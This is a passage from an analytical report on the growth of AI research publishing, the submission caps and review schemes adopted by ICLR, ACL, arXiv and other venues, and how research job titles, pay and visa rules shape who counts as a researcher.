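where P is the number of papers in a year, A is the number of people who published at least one, and Q is the average number of papers per author. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, so that each cause gets a share of the growth between two years:

log(P₂/P₁) = log(A₂/A₁) + log(Q₂/Q₁)

The table sorts authors by whether they posted a computer science paper only in 2021, only in 2025, or in both years. Each group's paper count is its number of authors multiplied by the average number of papers per author.

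| Group | Authors | Papers per author, 2021 | Papers per author, 2025 | Papers, 2021 | Papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 | 47,600 | 67,300 |
| Active in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.342 | – | 29,900 | – |
| New since 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.328 | – | 66,900 |
| Returned after a gap | 36,574 | – | 0.493 | – | 18,000 |
| All active in 2021 | 155,620 | 0.498 | – | 77,500 | – |
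| All active in 2025 | 308,583 | – | 0.493 | – | 152,200 |

The number of papers grew 1.96-fold and the number of authors grew 1.98-fold. Author growth accounts for about 101.5 per cent of the growth in papers (log 1.98 / log 1.96), which is above 100 because papers per author fell by 1 per cent. ICLR shows the same pattern over a longer period, with submissions growing 23.9-fold between 2017 and 2025 and the number of people submitting growing 25-fold.

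The average stayed steady, but who published and how much they published changed a good deal. Authors who were active in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41 per cent, but two thirds of the authors in 2025 were new, and they produced only a third as much each. More than half of the people who posted a paper in 2021 posted none in 2025.

Publication lists have also grown longer without each person writing more. Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the average number of papers per author rose from 1.54 to 2.36 a year, while the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.64 to 4.75. Dividing the first figure by the second gives each author credit for about 0.58 papers a year in the early period and 0.50 in the late one. This helps explain why Chen, Duan and colleagues found that the average AI professor's yearly paper count had more than doubled. A hiring committee that gives full credit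 for every paper on a CV will see a rise in productivity that mostly disappears when co-authors share the credit.

Growth in the number of authors accounts for 98.9 per cent of the increase between 2022 and 2025, the years after ChatGPT appeared, but this doesn't show that AI writing tools have had little effect. A person who publishes a first paper only because a language model helped to write it counts as a new author, not as higher output per author. When Li and colleagues gave all the credit for each paper to its first author, rising output per author explained 8.9 per cent of the increase, rather than 1.1. Their data also stop at the end of 2025, before the jump in submissions to NeurIPS 2026 and ICLR 2027.

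### Newcomers with a past, and a widening gap

About three quarters of the people who posted their first computer science paper to arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, most often in computer science. The 2024 newcomers included 26,104 people who had published only in other fields, mainly medicine, the life sciences and engineering. But the yearly number of newcomers with no earlier publication on record grew about 21-fold between 2010 and 2024, compared with sevenfold for those who had already published in computer science.

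Beginners in computer science are more likely to publish again if their first paper has an established co-author. Of those who started with one, 71 per cent published again within three years, compared with 52 per cent of those who started in a team of only beginners. An established co-author may teach a beginner how to do research, but more promising beginners may also find it easier to attract one. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

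Output is also growing more unequal. Li and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone produces the same amount and approaches 1 if one person produces everything. When credit for each paper is divided among its authors, the coefficient rose by 11 per cent between 2021 and 2025, the largest four-year rise since 2010. Their figures imply that the 2,512 people with more than four papers' worth of credit in 2025, fewer than 1 per cent of authors, produced about 11 per cent of all papers.

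The gap is widening even among people who used to publish similar amounts. Li and colleagues followed the 5 per cent of authors with the most first-author papers in 2018–2020. Among those active in both 2021 and 2025, average output rose by about a third, but the median stayed at two papers a year. If an employer raised its expectations in line with the average, it would be asking for an increase that the typical researcher even in this group has not achieved.

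Given these findings, a cap on prolific authors looks unpromising, because few people would reach it and most of the growth comes from others. New authors could help handle that growth by reviewing papers, and Li and colleagues recommend recruiting and training them. ICLR's organisers, however, doubt that people at the start of their careers can judge papers well enough.

### ICLR's two limits

For 2027 ICLR set two limits:

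- Nobody may be an author of more than 20 submissions.
- Nobody may be an author of more than one submission on which no author qualifies as a reciprocal reviewer.

An author qualifies with one accepted paper at any of about two dozen conferences and journals in machine learning, language processing, computer vision, robotics and general AI. During abstract submission, the organisers flag any author who exceeds either limit. If an author is still over a limit when full papers are due, the organisers desk-reject papers at random until everyone is within the limits.

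The newcomer limit applies only to papers without a qualified author. If nobody on the language-model team has published at one of these venues, the team can submit its paper on the two-point gain, but no member can then submit a study of how the gain changes with model size unless a qualified researcher joins as an author. Newcomers with qualified co-authors can submit up to 20 papers, like everyone else.

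The rules also require reviewing. Every paper with a qualified author needs one who has registered to review at least three papers, and anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six. But someone with 20 submissions can meet that requirement with six reviews, while the 20 papers need 60 if each gets three. Co-authors may make up some of the difference, but the rules don't require them to unless they have three submissions of their own.

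In a blog post, the ICLR program chairs explain that a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have enough experts to review its papers. AI has made the shortage worse, because people can now generate "paper-shaped objects" on subjects they don't understand. The chairs report that about 20 per cent of submissions in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. About 40 per cent of these had authors with several such papers. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of the group, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee.

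The chairs' figures don't quite match the conference's other totals. A quarter of a fifth of 19,525 is about 980 papers, but ICLR reported only 779 desk rejections for 2026. The chairs may have included papers that the organisers removed for format errors before counting the valid ones. Even so, if the group's acceptance rate after desk rejection was half that of the others, it supplied roughly 450 of the more than 5,300 accepted papers. The chairs call many of the group's papers excellent.

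The limit of 20 is meant to stop mass submission and to stop a few qualified people from lending their names to very many newcomers' papers. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors exceeded it in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the limit that high to protect junior researchers in large groups. These researchers cannot always decide whether the head of the group is listed as an author, and they could have lost their submissions if a lower limit had been introduced at short notice.

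The chairs admit that the newcomer limit has other drawbacks. An established scientist from another field may have published only at venues that ICLR does not list, as many of the arXiv entrants from medicine and engineering presumably have. A junior researcher may have several good papers waiting because earlier conferences reviewed them badly. The limit also encourages *gift authorship*, in which somebody appears as an author without having contributed, because adding a qualified researcher's name now lets a team submit a paper that it otherwise could not. The chairs are looking for such arrangements and ask people to report them, but an invented contribution is hard to disprove if everyone on the paper agrees about it.

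### What other venues limit

Other organisers limit different things. *Change the Funnel* reports the caps at ACL and at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, and *Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026) reports the fee at IJCAI-ECAI, a general AI conference.

| Venue | Rule |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers per author, and one without a qualified reviewer |
| CVPR 2027 | 25 papers per author |
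| ACL, from October 2026 | 20 papers per author, 5 as first author; papers that bring no qualified reviewer or chair enter a lottery |
| ICML 2026 | Related papers by the same author must cite and discuss one another |
| IJCAI-ECAI 2026 | $100 for each paper after the first |
| TMLR | A quota of papers for each reviewer and editor; the journal can pause submissions |
| arXiv, from October 2026 | Two submissions a month per submitter, and three active at once |

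ICML's rule targets people who divide one piece of work into many papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, call these "thinly sliced contributions" and blame generative AI for making them more common. Authors must treat their other submissions as earlier work. If two submissions are on related topics, each must cite and discuss the other, and the authors must supply anonymous copies so that reviewers can compare them. Five papers on one idea will then look much less original than they would separately. A numerical cap would allow all five, but would stop a large laboratory from submitting 21 unrelated papers.

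If a paper submitted to ICML involves serious abuse of the system, the organisers may desk-reject every other submission by any of its authors. The head of a large group could lose all of the group's papers because of one student's misconduct, even without knowing about it. This penalty gives researchers a strong reason to read a paper before signing it, but it also punishes co-authors who did nothing wrong.

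ACL ties the number of papers to the number of people who can review them. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) describes a reviewing crisis at the service, which handles papers for the ACL conferences. Of about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38 per cent came from authors with no available record of publications. Each submission must now bring a qualified reviewer or chair. Those that bring nobody enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity, and ACL plans to mentor people who do not yet qualify. A team of newcomers is therefore guaranteed one submission at ICLR but must enter the lottery at ACL. The policy lets ACL promise not to take on more papers than its reviewers can handle, which ICLR's limits do not guarantee.

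### arXiv's limits

arXiv relies on volunteer moderators to check what people post. In January 2026 it tightened its rule on endorsement, which new submitters need before they can post. They now get it automatically only if they have both an institutional email address and an earlier paper in the same area of arXiv. Anyone else has to find an established author who will vouch for them. For an experienced biologist posting a first machine-learning paper, the rule works much as it does for a beginner, and Li and colleagues want arXiv and the conferences to recognise experience gained elsewhere.

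Submissions kept growing under the stricter rule. arXiv received 40,363 in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of its policies. Submissions to its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years. Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, a newsletter, puts the total for September 2016 at about 9,900, so it had quadrupled in ten years.

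On 1 October arXiv introduced the limit of two submissions a month, including any that moderators reject. By Avasthi's account, arXiv argued that AI had removed a natural limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and that the new limit restores it. Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have rather than how much science people are doing. Someone whose AI agents run analyses overnight may get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi considers the result human science as long as a person chose the question and judged the answer.

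Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received about 42,000 papers in the first month under the limit, 4 per cent more than in September. One month is too short a test, because researchers often post papers soon after a conference deadline. ICLR's was at the end of September, so October might have been even busier without the limit. But a large effect was never likely, since the limit allows two papers a month, or 24 a year, and the average computer science author appeared on fewer than three a year in 2023–2025. The limit also applies to whoever submits the paper, so co-authors can presumably take turns. It should do more to stop individuals from posting dozens of papers than to reduce the total.

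### Testing the limits in a simulation

*Change the Funnel* tests ICLR's newcomer rule in a simulated conference. It begins with 30,000 authors and about 20,000 papers in each yearly cycle, and the pool of authors grows by 40 per cent a cycle. Each lead author has an ability that correlates with the quality of their papers, and a few authors write far more than the rest. A paper has 2.5 co-authors on average, and prolific authors are more likely to be co-authors. Three reviewers judge each paper, with as much noise as NeurIPS found in its own experiments. The conference always accepts the same share of the papers *written*, however many people are allowed to submit.

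For comparison, the simulation includes two stricter limits that no conference has adopted. One admits a paper only if at least one author has had a paper accepted before. The other lets each lead author submit only the two papers they think are best. The table shows the results in the third cycle, with a correlation of 0.5 between ability and quality.

| Limit | Papers submitted | Acceptance of the best 3% of papers written | Share of accepted papers from the bottom half | Share of blocked papers led by the newest authors |
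|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91% | 10.4% | – |
| ICLR's newcomer rule | 96.4% | 89% | 10.7% | 76% |
| An author with an earlier acceptance | 90.2% | 84% | 11.3% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 75.6% | 89% | 11.1% | 29% |

ICLR's rule saves about 4 per cent of reviewers' time and doesn't improve the accepted papers. Three quarters of the papers it blocks have a lead author who entered in the latest cycle, although these people make up only 29 per cent of the pool. The limit of two papers saves a quarter of reviewers' time and removes papers that are worse than average. But it also keeps about 6 per cent of the best papers from being read, and it works only if authors judge their own papers better than reviewers do. The rankings that Su and colleagues collected at ICML give that assumption some support.

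The small saving is plausible. ICLR's figures for 2026 suggest a similar one, since 40 per cent of a fifth is 8 per cent of all submissions. If the people who wrote those papers had typically submitted two each, the rule would have blocked half of them, or about 4 per cent of all submissions. The saving could be larger for 2027, because the chairs expected many more papers without a qualified author.

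The result on quality is much less secure, because it follows largely from the simulation's assumption that newcomers are as able as everyone else. The simulated reviews are also noisy, so authors with an earlier acceptance are better than the rest by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The papers that the rule blocks are then bound to be about as good as those it admits. At the real ICLR, though, reviewers who didn't know who had written the papers accepted those without a qualified author only half as often as those with one. The simulation also leaves out papers produced with almost no effort, which are a large part of the chairs' reason for the rule.

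The simulated authors also don't react to the rule. Some real authors will give up a plan to submit 50 generated papers, which would make the rule more useful than it looks in the simulation. Others will weaken it by adding a qualified researcher to the author list. Submissions for 2027 nearly tripled despite the limits, but nobody knows how many papers ICLR would have received without them. The chairs plan to share data on the results with other conferences.

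The burden on newcomers does not depend on these assumptions in the same way. The newcomer rule can restrict only people without an earlier acceptance, so it must fall mainly on new authors, whatever their ability. A defender can reply that most of them lose nothing, because they have only one paper to submit or have a qualified co-author. The rule harms a smaller group who work outside established laboratories and have more than one good paper.

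Zhong objects to the caps on authors with many papers for a different reason, expecting teams to remove names from papers rather than submit fewer. At ICLR 2025, the person with the most submissions was on 42, and the person ranked 25th was on 21. The most first-author submissions anyone had was 7, and the person ranked 25th by that count had 4. Since the first author has usually done most of the work, few if any of the people with more than 20 submissions can have been the main author of most of them. If a cap forced one of these people off a paper, their coauthors could still submit it.

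Zhong admits to having no direct evidence of this, but the counts make it likely. If a cap removes a senior researcher who contributed only a name or a little advice, the author list becomes more accurate, but reviewers still have just as many papers to read.

### Reading summaries first

*Change the Funnel* proposes keeping submissions open to everyone and spending less time on most papers. Every submission names one of its authors as a *peer*, who must read for the conference whether or not that person has published before. The review then has three stages:

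1. An AI system reads every paper, checks that it is clear and free of basic errors, and turns back the worst fifth. Organisers can leave this stage out.
2. The AI system drafts a summary of each remaining paper, which the authors correct. It covers the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence offered. Peers sort these summaries in sets of ten, from best to worst, and twenty different peers rank each one.
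3. The top 30 per cent of all submissions go to three peers each for a full review, which checks whether the paper delivers what its summary claims.

At six minutes for each summary in a set and two hours for a full review, the average number of hours per submission is

0.8 × 20 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 3 × 2 = 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4

compared with six hours for three full reviews of everything. In the simulation, a paper that ranks between the top 3 and the top 10 per cent has a 95.5 per cent chance of acceptance, instead of 74 per cent today. A paper from the bottom half has a 0.3 per cent chance instead of 5.

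These results assume that a peer learns as much about a paper's quality from six minutes with a summary as a reviewer now learns from two hours with the whole paper. Nobody has measured whether this is true. But even if the sorting is three times as noisy as a full review, the chance for the same strong papers falls only to 85.8 per cent, because twenty rough opinions average out better than three careful ones. The scheme drops to today's level only if all the peers' judgements, including their full reviews, are about six times as noisy.

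Astronomers who apply for telescope time at the ALMA observatory already rank their competitors' proposals, ten at a time. Across more than 8,000 proposals in five rounds, these rankings followed the same general patterns as those of the expert panels they replaced. But a proposal describes work not yet done, so its readers have no results to check. The metric learning papers whose gains later vanished would have looked excellent in summary, because they reported a new idea and doubled accuracy. In this scheme, only the full reviews could have caught their badly tuned baselines. For every 1,000 submissions there would be 300 finalists for 245 places, so the conference could reject up to 55 faulty papers and still fill its program.

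Seven in ten authors would also get no written review, only a report from the AI system and, if their paper passed it, the approximate rank of its summary. A peer could gain by ranking competitors low, and the defences against this are untested. Twenty people reading quickly may also prefer work that is easy to summarise over an unfamiliar idea, so the scheme might most disadvantage the papers for which NeurIPS created its Concept and Feasibility type.

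The proposal is fairer to newcomers than ICLR's rule, but it relies on them to judge papers, and ICLR's chairs think many newcomers cannot yet do that well. A conference could test this with little extra work by having newcomers and experienced reviewers rank the same summaries, then comparing both rankings with the results of full reviews.

### Paying with reviews

Zhong would keep the stages of review as they are and change what people get for reviewing. Conferences now make reviewing compulsory, which Zhong calls a "slow-acting poison" because people who cannot refuse will do as little as possible. The available punishment is too severe for ordinary carelessness. In 2025, CVPR desk-rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers because their authors had abandoned their reviewing or done it extremely badly, but a reviewer who writes "needs more experiments" on every paper does not risk that penalty.

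Zhong's alternative is a currency called OpenReview Points, named after the website most of these conferences use for reviewing. The prices below are only illustrations.

| Earning | Points | Spending | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard review | 1 | Skip an assigned reviewing duty | 5 |
| An emergency review | 2 | Excuse a co-author from reviewing | 10 |
| Recognition as an outstanding reviewer | 3 extra | Request another expert reviewer | 50 |
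| Taking on that extra expert review | 50 | Free registration | 100 |

Authors would also put down a deposit of perhaps 10 points for each paper. They would get it back if the conference accepted the paper or if the paper was at least a fair attempt, and lose it if, for example, every reviewer gave the paper a low score. People who send the same flawed paper to one conference after another could lose a deposit each time, whereas a yearly cap does not deter them. The deposit also depends on the judgment reviewers make most consistently, since the two NeurIPS committees agreed far more often about poor papers than about outstanding ones.

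A cash fee could also discourage weak submissions, but $100 matters far more to a student without funding than to a large company, whereas anyone can earn points by working. For the same reason, Zhong would forbid people to sell or give away points. Other reviewers and the area chair could vote to deduct points for a bad review, and the reviewer could appeal. A mistaken deduction would do much less harm than a mistaken desk rejection.

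Newcomers are the difficult case here too. They have no points, and under most current rules they don't qualify to earn any by reviewing. Zhong would give them a starting balance and return their first few deposits in full. That is easier on newcomers than ICLR's limit, but people could create new accounts to get the free points unless the website checked identities carefully.

The size of the deposit would need adjusting, as Zhong acknowledges. A paper uses three or four reviews, so a deposit of 10 points requires its authors to have done about three times as much reviewing as the paper will need. A student with three papers would need 30 points, which means doing 30 standard reviews or using some of their co-authors' saved points. A deposit of four points would be closer to the number of reviews a paper uses. Zhong offers no experiment or simulation in support of the scheme. It would work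 best if several conferences accepted the same points, but rival organisers have rarely agreed on this. One conference could still start alone by using points to allocate the free registrations it already gives its best reviewers.

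## The title of researcher: what it signals and who claims it

Conferences decide who may submit and review partly by counting people's earlier papers. Companies make a similar judgment when they hire, and must also choose a job title. Someone on the language-model team who raised the score from 71 to 73 could be called a research scientist, a research engineer, an applied scientist or a member of technical staff, depending mostly on the employer.

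The OECD's Frascati Manual counts professionals as researchers if they conceive or create new knowledge, whatever their job title, and it includes doctoral students who do R&D. This definition covers an engineer who thinks of a new way to train a model but excludes a research scientist who only maintains software. Employers, applicants and immigration officers have other purposes, for which it can matter a good deal who looks like a researcher on paper.

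### Four titles

According to *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a chapter from the same career guide as *Working in research vs. working in production*, research scientists traditionally come up with original ideas and research engineers set up and run the experiments to test them. Scientists typically need a PhD, first-author papers at leading conferences, or both, while engineers need neither, although papers help. However, according to the chapter, the two jobs are identical on some teams and the separate titles are mainly a product of bureaucracy, though scientists are supposed to have more academic standing and are often better paid.

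Amazon and Microsoft also employ applied scientists. Zeng, a manager who has taken part in more than 200 rounds of interviews at Amazon, describes the role there in *How to build a successful career as a scientist at Amazon*. Amazon expects both research scientists and applied scientists to know a field such as machine learning or robotics in depth. Applied scientists must also be good at writing software, because they help put their algorithms into production. Amazon judges applied research mainly by how much it helps customers. Zeng has noticed that recruits from basic research sometimes find this hard, and recommends balancing curiosity with solving the problem, which is close to Pasteur's quadrant.

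Amazon does not always require a doctorate. It accepts a master's degree with four years' experience instead in *Applied Scientist*, an advertisement for a job on programs that write code, but it also lists patents or papers at leading venues among its requirements. Amazon Science's *No PhD, no problem* profiles Sneha Rajana, who joined the company as a software engineer and became an applied scientist.

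"Member of technical staff" is an old title from Bell Labs. OpenAI and Anthropic now give it to researchers and engineers regardless of seniority, according to The Next Web's *Workday’s CTO traded his C-suite title for a technical staff role*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers". He gives a reason in *It’s time to become an ML engineer*, arguing that great engineers can contribute as much to the field as great researchers because the field consists of building and studying software systems.

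### What employers ask for and what they pay

Job advertisements show where these titles still differ. In its *Research Scientist* advertisement, online in November 2026, OpenAI wants people who have come up with new ideas or improved existing ones, as shown by first-author papers or projects, and who can run a research agenda on their own. In its *Research Engineer* advertisement, it wants strong programmers who have worked on large distributed systems, in which many computers share one task, and does not mention papers. But it also expects these engineers to help build "the science behind the algorithms", and it offers both groups the same base salary.

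A third advertisement, OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, covers three titles with one list of duties and one salary range, $295,000 to $445,000. The people hired will work on AI systems meant to eventually do OpenAI's research themselves.

Google DeepMind distinguishes more sharply between research scientists and research engineers in its hiring requirements. Its *Research Scientist, Information Quality* posting requires a PhD and a strong record of papers at venues like NeurIPS, while its *Research Engineer, Frontier AI, Incubation, DeepMind* posting (2026) requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. But the engineer will design algorithms and new evaluation methods, the scientist is expected to get research into Google's products, and both jobs have the same salary range.

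The requirements for research engineers and research scientists can also be nearly the same. Google DeepMind asked applicants for *Research Engineer, Gemini Data* to have a master's degree or a PhD, and applicants for *Research Scientist, Robotics* to have a PhD or equivalent practical experience. For *Frontier AI Research Scientist, DeepMind* (2026), it required at least one paper submitted to a conference, a journal or a public repository, so a preprint would do even if no venue had accepted it.

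| Employer | Title | Qualifications required | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research scientist | A record of ideas, such as first-author papers or projects | $250,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI | Research engineer | Programming and distributed systems | $250,000–445,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Research scientist, information quality | PhD and a strong publication record | $174,000–252,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Research engineer, frontier AI | Bachelor's degree or equivalent experience | $174,000–252,000 |
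| Google DeepMind | Research scientist, robotics | PhD or equivalent experience | $166,000–244,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Research engineer, Gemini data | Master's degree or PhD | $166,000–244,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Research scientist, frontier AI | PhD or equivalent experience, and one paper submitted | $147,000–211,000 |
| Amazon | Applied scientist | PhD, or a master's degree and four years' experience; patents or papers | $142,800–222,200 |

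In these advertisements, job level and employer affect base pay more than whether the title is "scientist" or "engineer". Google has offered $207,000 to $300,000 for a research engineer who would develop new algorithms and formulate hypotheses, more than for any DeepMind scientist in the table. The career guide's claim that scientists often earn more could still be true, because the advertised ranges are wide and leave out bonuses and shares, which can be worth more than the salary. At OpenAI, the salaries of two people hired within the same range could differ by $195,000.

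Hiring tests for scientists and engineers differ less than the titles suggest. *Applying for technical roles*, an older guide by Behbahani, Parkyn and Rosca, describes interviews at DeepMind. Candidates for scientist roles took a quiz on mathematics, statistics, computer science and machine learning, wrote code, and then gave a talk and had several short interviews about their own research. Candidates for engineer roles had interviews split about evenly between coding and research knowledge. Parkyn, who ran recruitment, said DeepMind did not put too much weight on scientists' publications, since most of those it hired already had a doctorate. Rosca, a research engineer, said engineers often led projects and gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go.

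Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, concludes from advertisements and company statements like these that the titles now mark positions on a spectrum, from inventing methods to putting them into products. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because an advertisement describes the person an employer hopes to attract, and companies that want engineers have good reason to say that engineers do research. Piskala did not measure how people with different titles spend their time, which would be necessary to find out whether the jobs have merged.

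### Musk abolishes the word

On 29 July 2025 Aditya Gupta, an employee of xAI, posted on X that the company was looking for "researchers and engineers" to expand its reinforcement learning with feedback from users. Elon Musk replied that xAI was deleting the distinction that day (NDTV, 2025). He called the distinction a thinly disguised "two-tier engineering system" and said "researcher" was a "relic term from academia". He wrote that SpaceX, his rocket company, did more meaningful research on rockets and satellites than all university laboratories combined, without using the "pretentious, low-accountability term". Gupta corrected the post to say that xAI wanted "solid engineers".

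LeCun disagreed. A year earlier he had described himself to Musk as "a scientist, not a business or product person" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024). He now argued that research and engineering differ in their methods and time horizons, and that a company that judges both by the same criteria risks killing breakthrough innovation. He thought breakthroughs need teams that can work for a long time with little interference from managers and product plans. He pointed out that Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC had kept research separate from engineering.

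Musk was at least partly right about the two tiers. If scientists have more standing and often more pay than engineers who do the same work, as the career guide suggests, the engineers have a fair complaint. But a company can abolish the titles and keep the tiers. *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job advertisement xAI was running by April 2026, describes the company's structure as flat and offers $180,000 to $600,000 a year for work on reinforcement learning. One person with this title could therefore earn more than three times as much as another, a difference that two separate titles would at least have made visible.

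His point about accountability is weaker, and he gave no evidence for it. When a rocket explodes, its faults are obvious whatever its designers call themselves. A language model's score of 73 may be a lucky result picked from 20 runs, and calling the person who reports it an engineer doesn't make the luck easier to detect. Engineers have to answer for whether a product works, but researchers who publish their methods also have to answer for whether their explanation is true, and any competitor can try to refute it.

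### Companies with one title

Anthropic comes closest to a test of LeCun's argument. In July 2025 it wrote on its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, that large models had dissolved the boundary between research and engineering, and that new hires on both sides shared the title of member of technical staff. It also said that all its papers had engineers among their authors, often as first author. Engineers can evidently do publishable research at a company that doesn't give them a separate title, though Anthropic wrote this to attract engineers and gave no figures.

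However, Anthropic explained on the same page that most candidates were strong in either engineering or research, so it had designed different interviews for them. It advised people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they would do much better. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* still gave that advice in November 2026 but no longer mentioned the single title. Anthropic's *Join our team* includes openings for a "Staff Research Engineer" and several kinds of software engineer. OpenAI is reluctant to sort people into buckets, but it has advertised for a plain "researcher" in *Researcher, Alignment Science*.

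These companies haven't shown that LeCun is wrong about breakthroughs, since OpenAI's GPT models rely on Google's Transformer. But the career guide cites the Transformer paper as a case where scientists and engineers contributed equally, so the people who made that breakthrough didn't divide the work by title.

Bell Labs doesn't fully support either LeCun's or Musk's position. It had a separate research division, as LeCun said, but its scientists and engineers all had the title "member of technical staff." Its success therefore supports giving some people more time and judging them by different criteria, which doesn't require a different title. Musk could have abolished the title "researcher" and still protected a team from product deadlines. The title doesn't guarantee more time either, since a company could call everyone a researcher and give them three months to raise a benchmark score.

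### How much title inflation there is

Startups may give the scientist title more freely than large companies do, because they need some way to attract people. The career guide's evidence for this is one candidate who turned down a research engineer title at one of the biggest technology companies for a research scientist title at a startup. The story shows that the title mattered to this candidate, but it doesn't show that the startup's job involved less research than the title implied, or that other startups do the same.

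In a listing that closed in November 2025, Google DeepMind advertised for a *Research Engineer, Materials Science* but described the recruit as an "embedded Software Engineer" who would build the infrastructure for other people's experiments. The title may be inflated, or somebody may have put a new heading on an old text. Piskala quotes a new research scientist at Meta who had a standard software-engineering interview and expected to write mainly internal tools. By that person's account, the grander title of research scientist went with an ordinary programming job.

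This shows that employers use the titles loosely. Nobody appears to have followed a set of jobs over time to find out whether the titles have also inflated, so that the same work now gets a grander title than it used to. A study could test this by comparing the titles and duties in job advertisements from several years, then asking the people hired what they actually do.

In some of the best-known recent job changes, people have taken plainer titles. In March 2026 Anthropic hired Peter Bailis, the chief technology officer of the software company Workday and a former assistant professor at Stanford, as a member of technical staff. Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram, left his post as Anthropic's chief product officer for the same title. *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*, a Business Insider article, describes the title as one of the more prestigious in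 the technology industry. The prestige must come from the employer, since the title doesn't indicate rank or type of work.

The pay helps too. Business Insider found base salaries of $300,000 to $405,000 for technical staff at Anthropic and $210,000 to $530,000 at OpenAI. The figures come from applications for the H-1B, a common work visa for skilled foreigners, so they cover only some employees and leave out shares.

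### Why people want to count as researchers

Some companies now use the title of researcher less, but a record of research is as valuable as ever. Fortune (2026) calls NeurIPS a "prime hunting ground" for AI companies, where a strong showing can lead directly to a job offer. Competition for researchers became extreme in the summer of 2025, when Meta was building a new laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. *The New York Times* reported that Meta had recruited Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme, with a package worth about $250 million over four years.

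Deitke had no doctorate but had won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS 2022. His case is a poor guide to what a typical paper is worth, because companies were bidding for a very small group and knew about their skills from several sources. But students can easily conclude that a NeurIPS paper is the way into the field, and Reiter noted that some need papers even to start a PhD.

Papers can also help people qualify to live and work in the United States. The EB-1A green card allows people of "extraordinary ability" to settle there without a job offer. Applicants who haven't won a prize on the level of the Nobel must meet at least three of ten criteria. The ten include having written scholarly articles and having judged the work of others in the field. The O-1A, a temporary work visa, requires three of eight criteria, and its list includes the same two.

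A machine-learning researcher with a few conference papers and reviews can therefore claim two of the three criteria. A high salary or an original contribution of major significance could supply the third. The immigration agency specifically mentions reviewing papers for scholarly conferences in its guidance. Many authors now get this evidence of extraordinary ability because NeurIPS or ICLR requires them to review.

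An EB-1A visa applicant who meets three criteria must still convince an immigration officer that the evidence as a whole puts them among the small percentage at the very top of the field. The officer can give compulsory reviewing little weight. Even so, the rules give foreign researchers a reason to collect papers and reviews regardless of what anyone learns from them. Nobody knows how much this adds to the number of submissions.

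The law also has a category for "outstanding professors and researchers", the EB-1B. Applicants need international recognition, three years of experience in teaching or research, and an offer of a permanent post. A private company can sponsor them for a research post only if it employs at least three people full-time in research. Applicants are judged on the work they do, so Musk's "engineers" could still qualify, though the old title might have made their case easier to argue.

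### High-school authors and paid mentoring

Younger people have also begun to accumulate papers of their own. In 2024 NeurIPS opened a track for high-school students and invited projects on machine learning for social impact. It required the students to do all the work themselves. The organisers received 330 projects, selected 21 as spotlight projects and gave awards to four.

Many researchers complained that the idea would bring the competition for university places into a scientific conference and favour teenagers whose parents worked in the field or could pay for tutors. NeurIPS judged the projects separately, so they took no conference places from other researchers. The complaint about privilege is harder to answer, because organisers cannot tell from a finished project how much help its authors had.

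Some companies sell students help with producing research papers. Landymore's *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say* summarises a December 2025 *Guardian* report on Kevin Zhu, a recent computer science graduate of the University of California, Berkeley, who said he had published 113 papers on AI that year. NeurIPS was presenting 89 of them the week of the report. Zhu runs Algoverse, which charges high-school and college students $3,325 for a 12-week online course in which they are expected to submit work to AI conferences. Many of his co-authors were students on the course.

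Hany Farid, a computer science professor at Berkeley, had drawn attention to these numbers on LinkedIn. He said he couldn't carefully *read* 100 technical papers in a year. He called Zhu's papers a "disaster", said Zhu could not have contributed meaningfully to them, and was fairly convinced that AI tools had produced them entirely.

Zhu did not tell the *Guardian* whether AI had written any of the papers. He said his teams used ordinary tools such as spellcheckers and reference managers, and sometimes used language models to edit the text or make it clearer. He described the papers as team efforts and said he at least reviewed the methods and commented on full drafts.

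The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Zhu spent ten hours on each paper, 113 papers would take 1,130 hours, or about 28 working weeks. One person can supervise student projects at that rate, but can hardly take part in the research and check its results. Whether Zhu should be listed as an author then depends on whether reviewing a plan and commenting on a draft is enough for authorship. Heads of large university laboratories are sometimes listed as authors for doing no more than that, though on fewer papers.

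Farid's suspicion about AI remains unconfirmed, because Landymore reports no particular error in any of the papers and a high count cannot show how somebody wrote them. Landymore also does not say how many of the 89 NeurIPS papers were in the main track and how many were at workshops, which are generally much easier to get into. An admissions officer who reads "published at NeurIPS" in an application cannot tell which is meant either.

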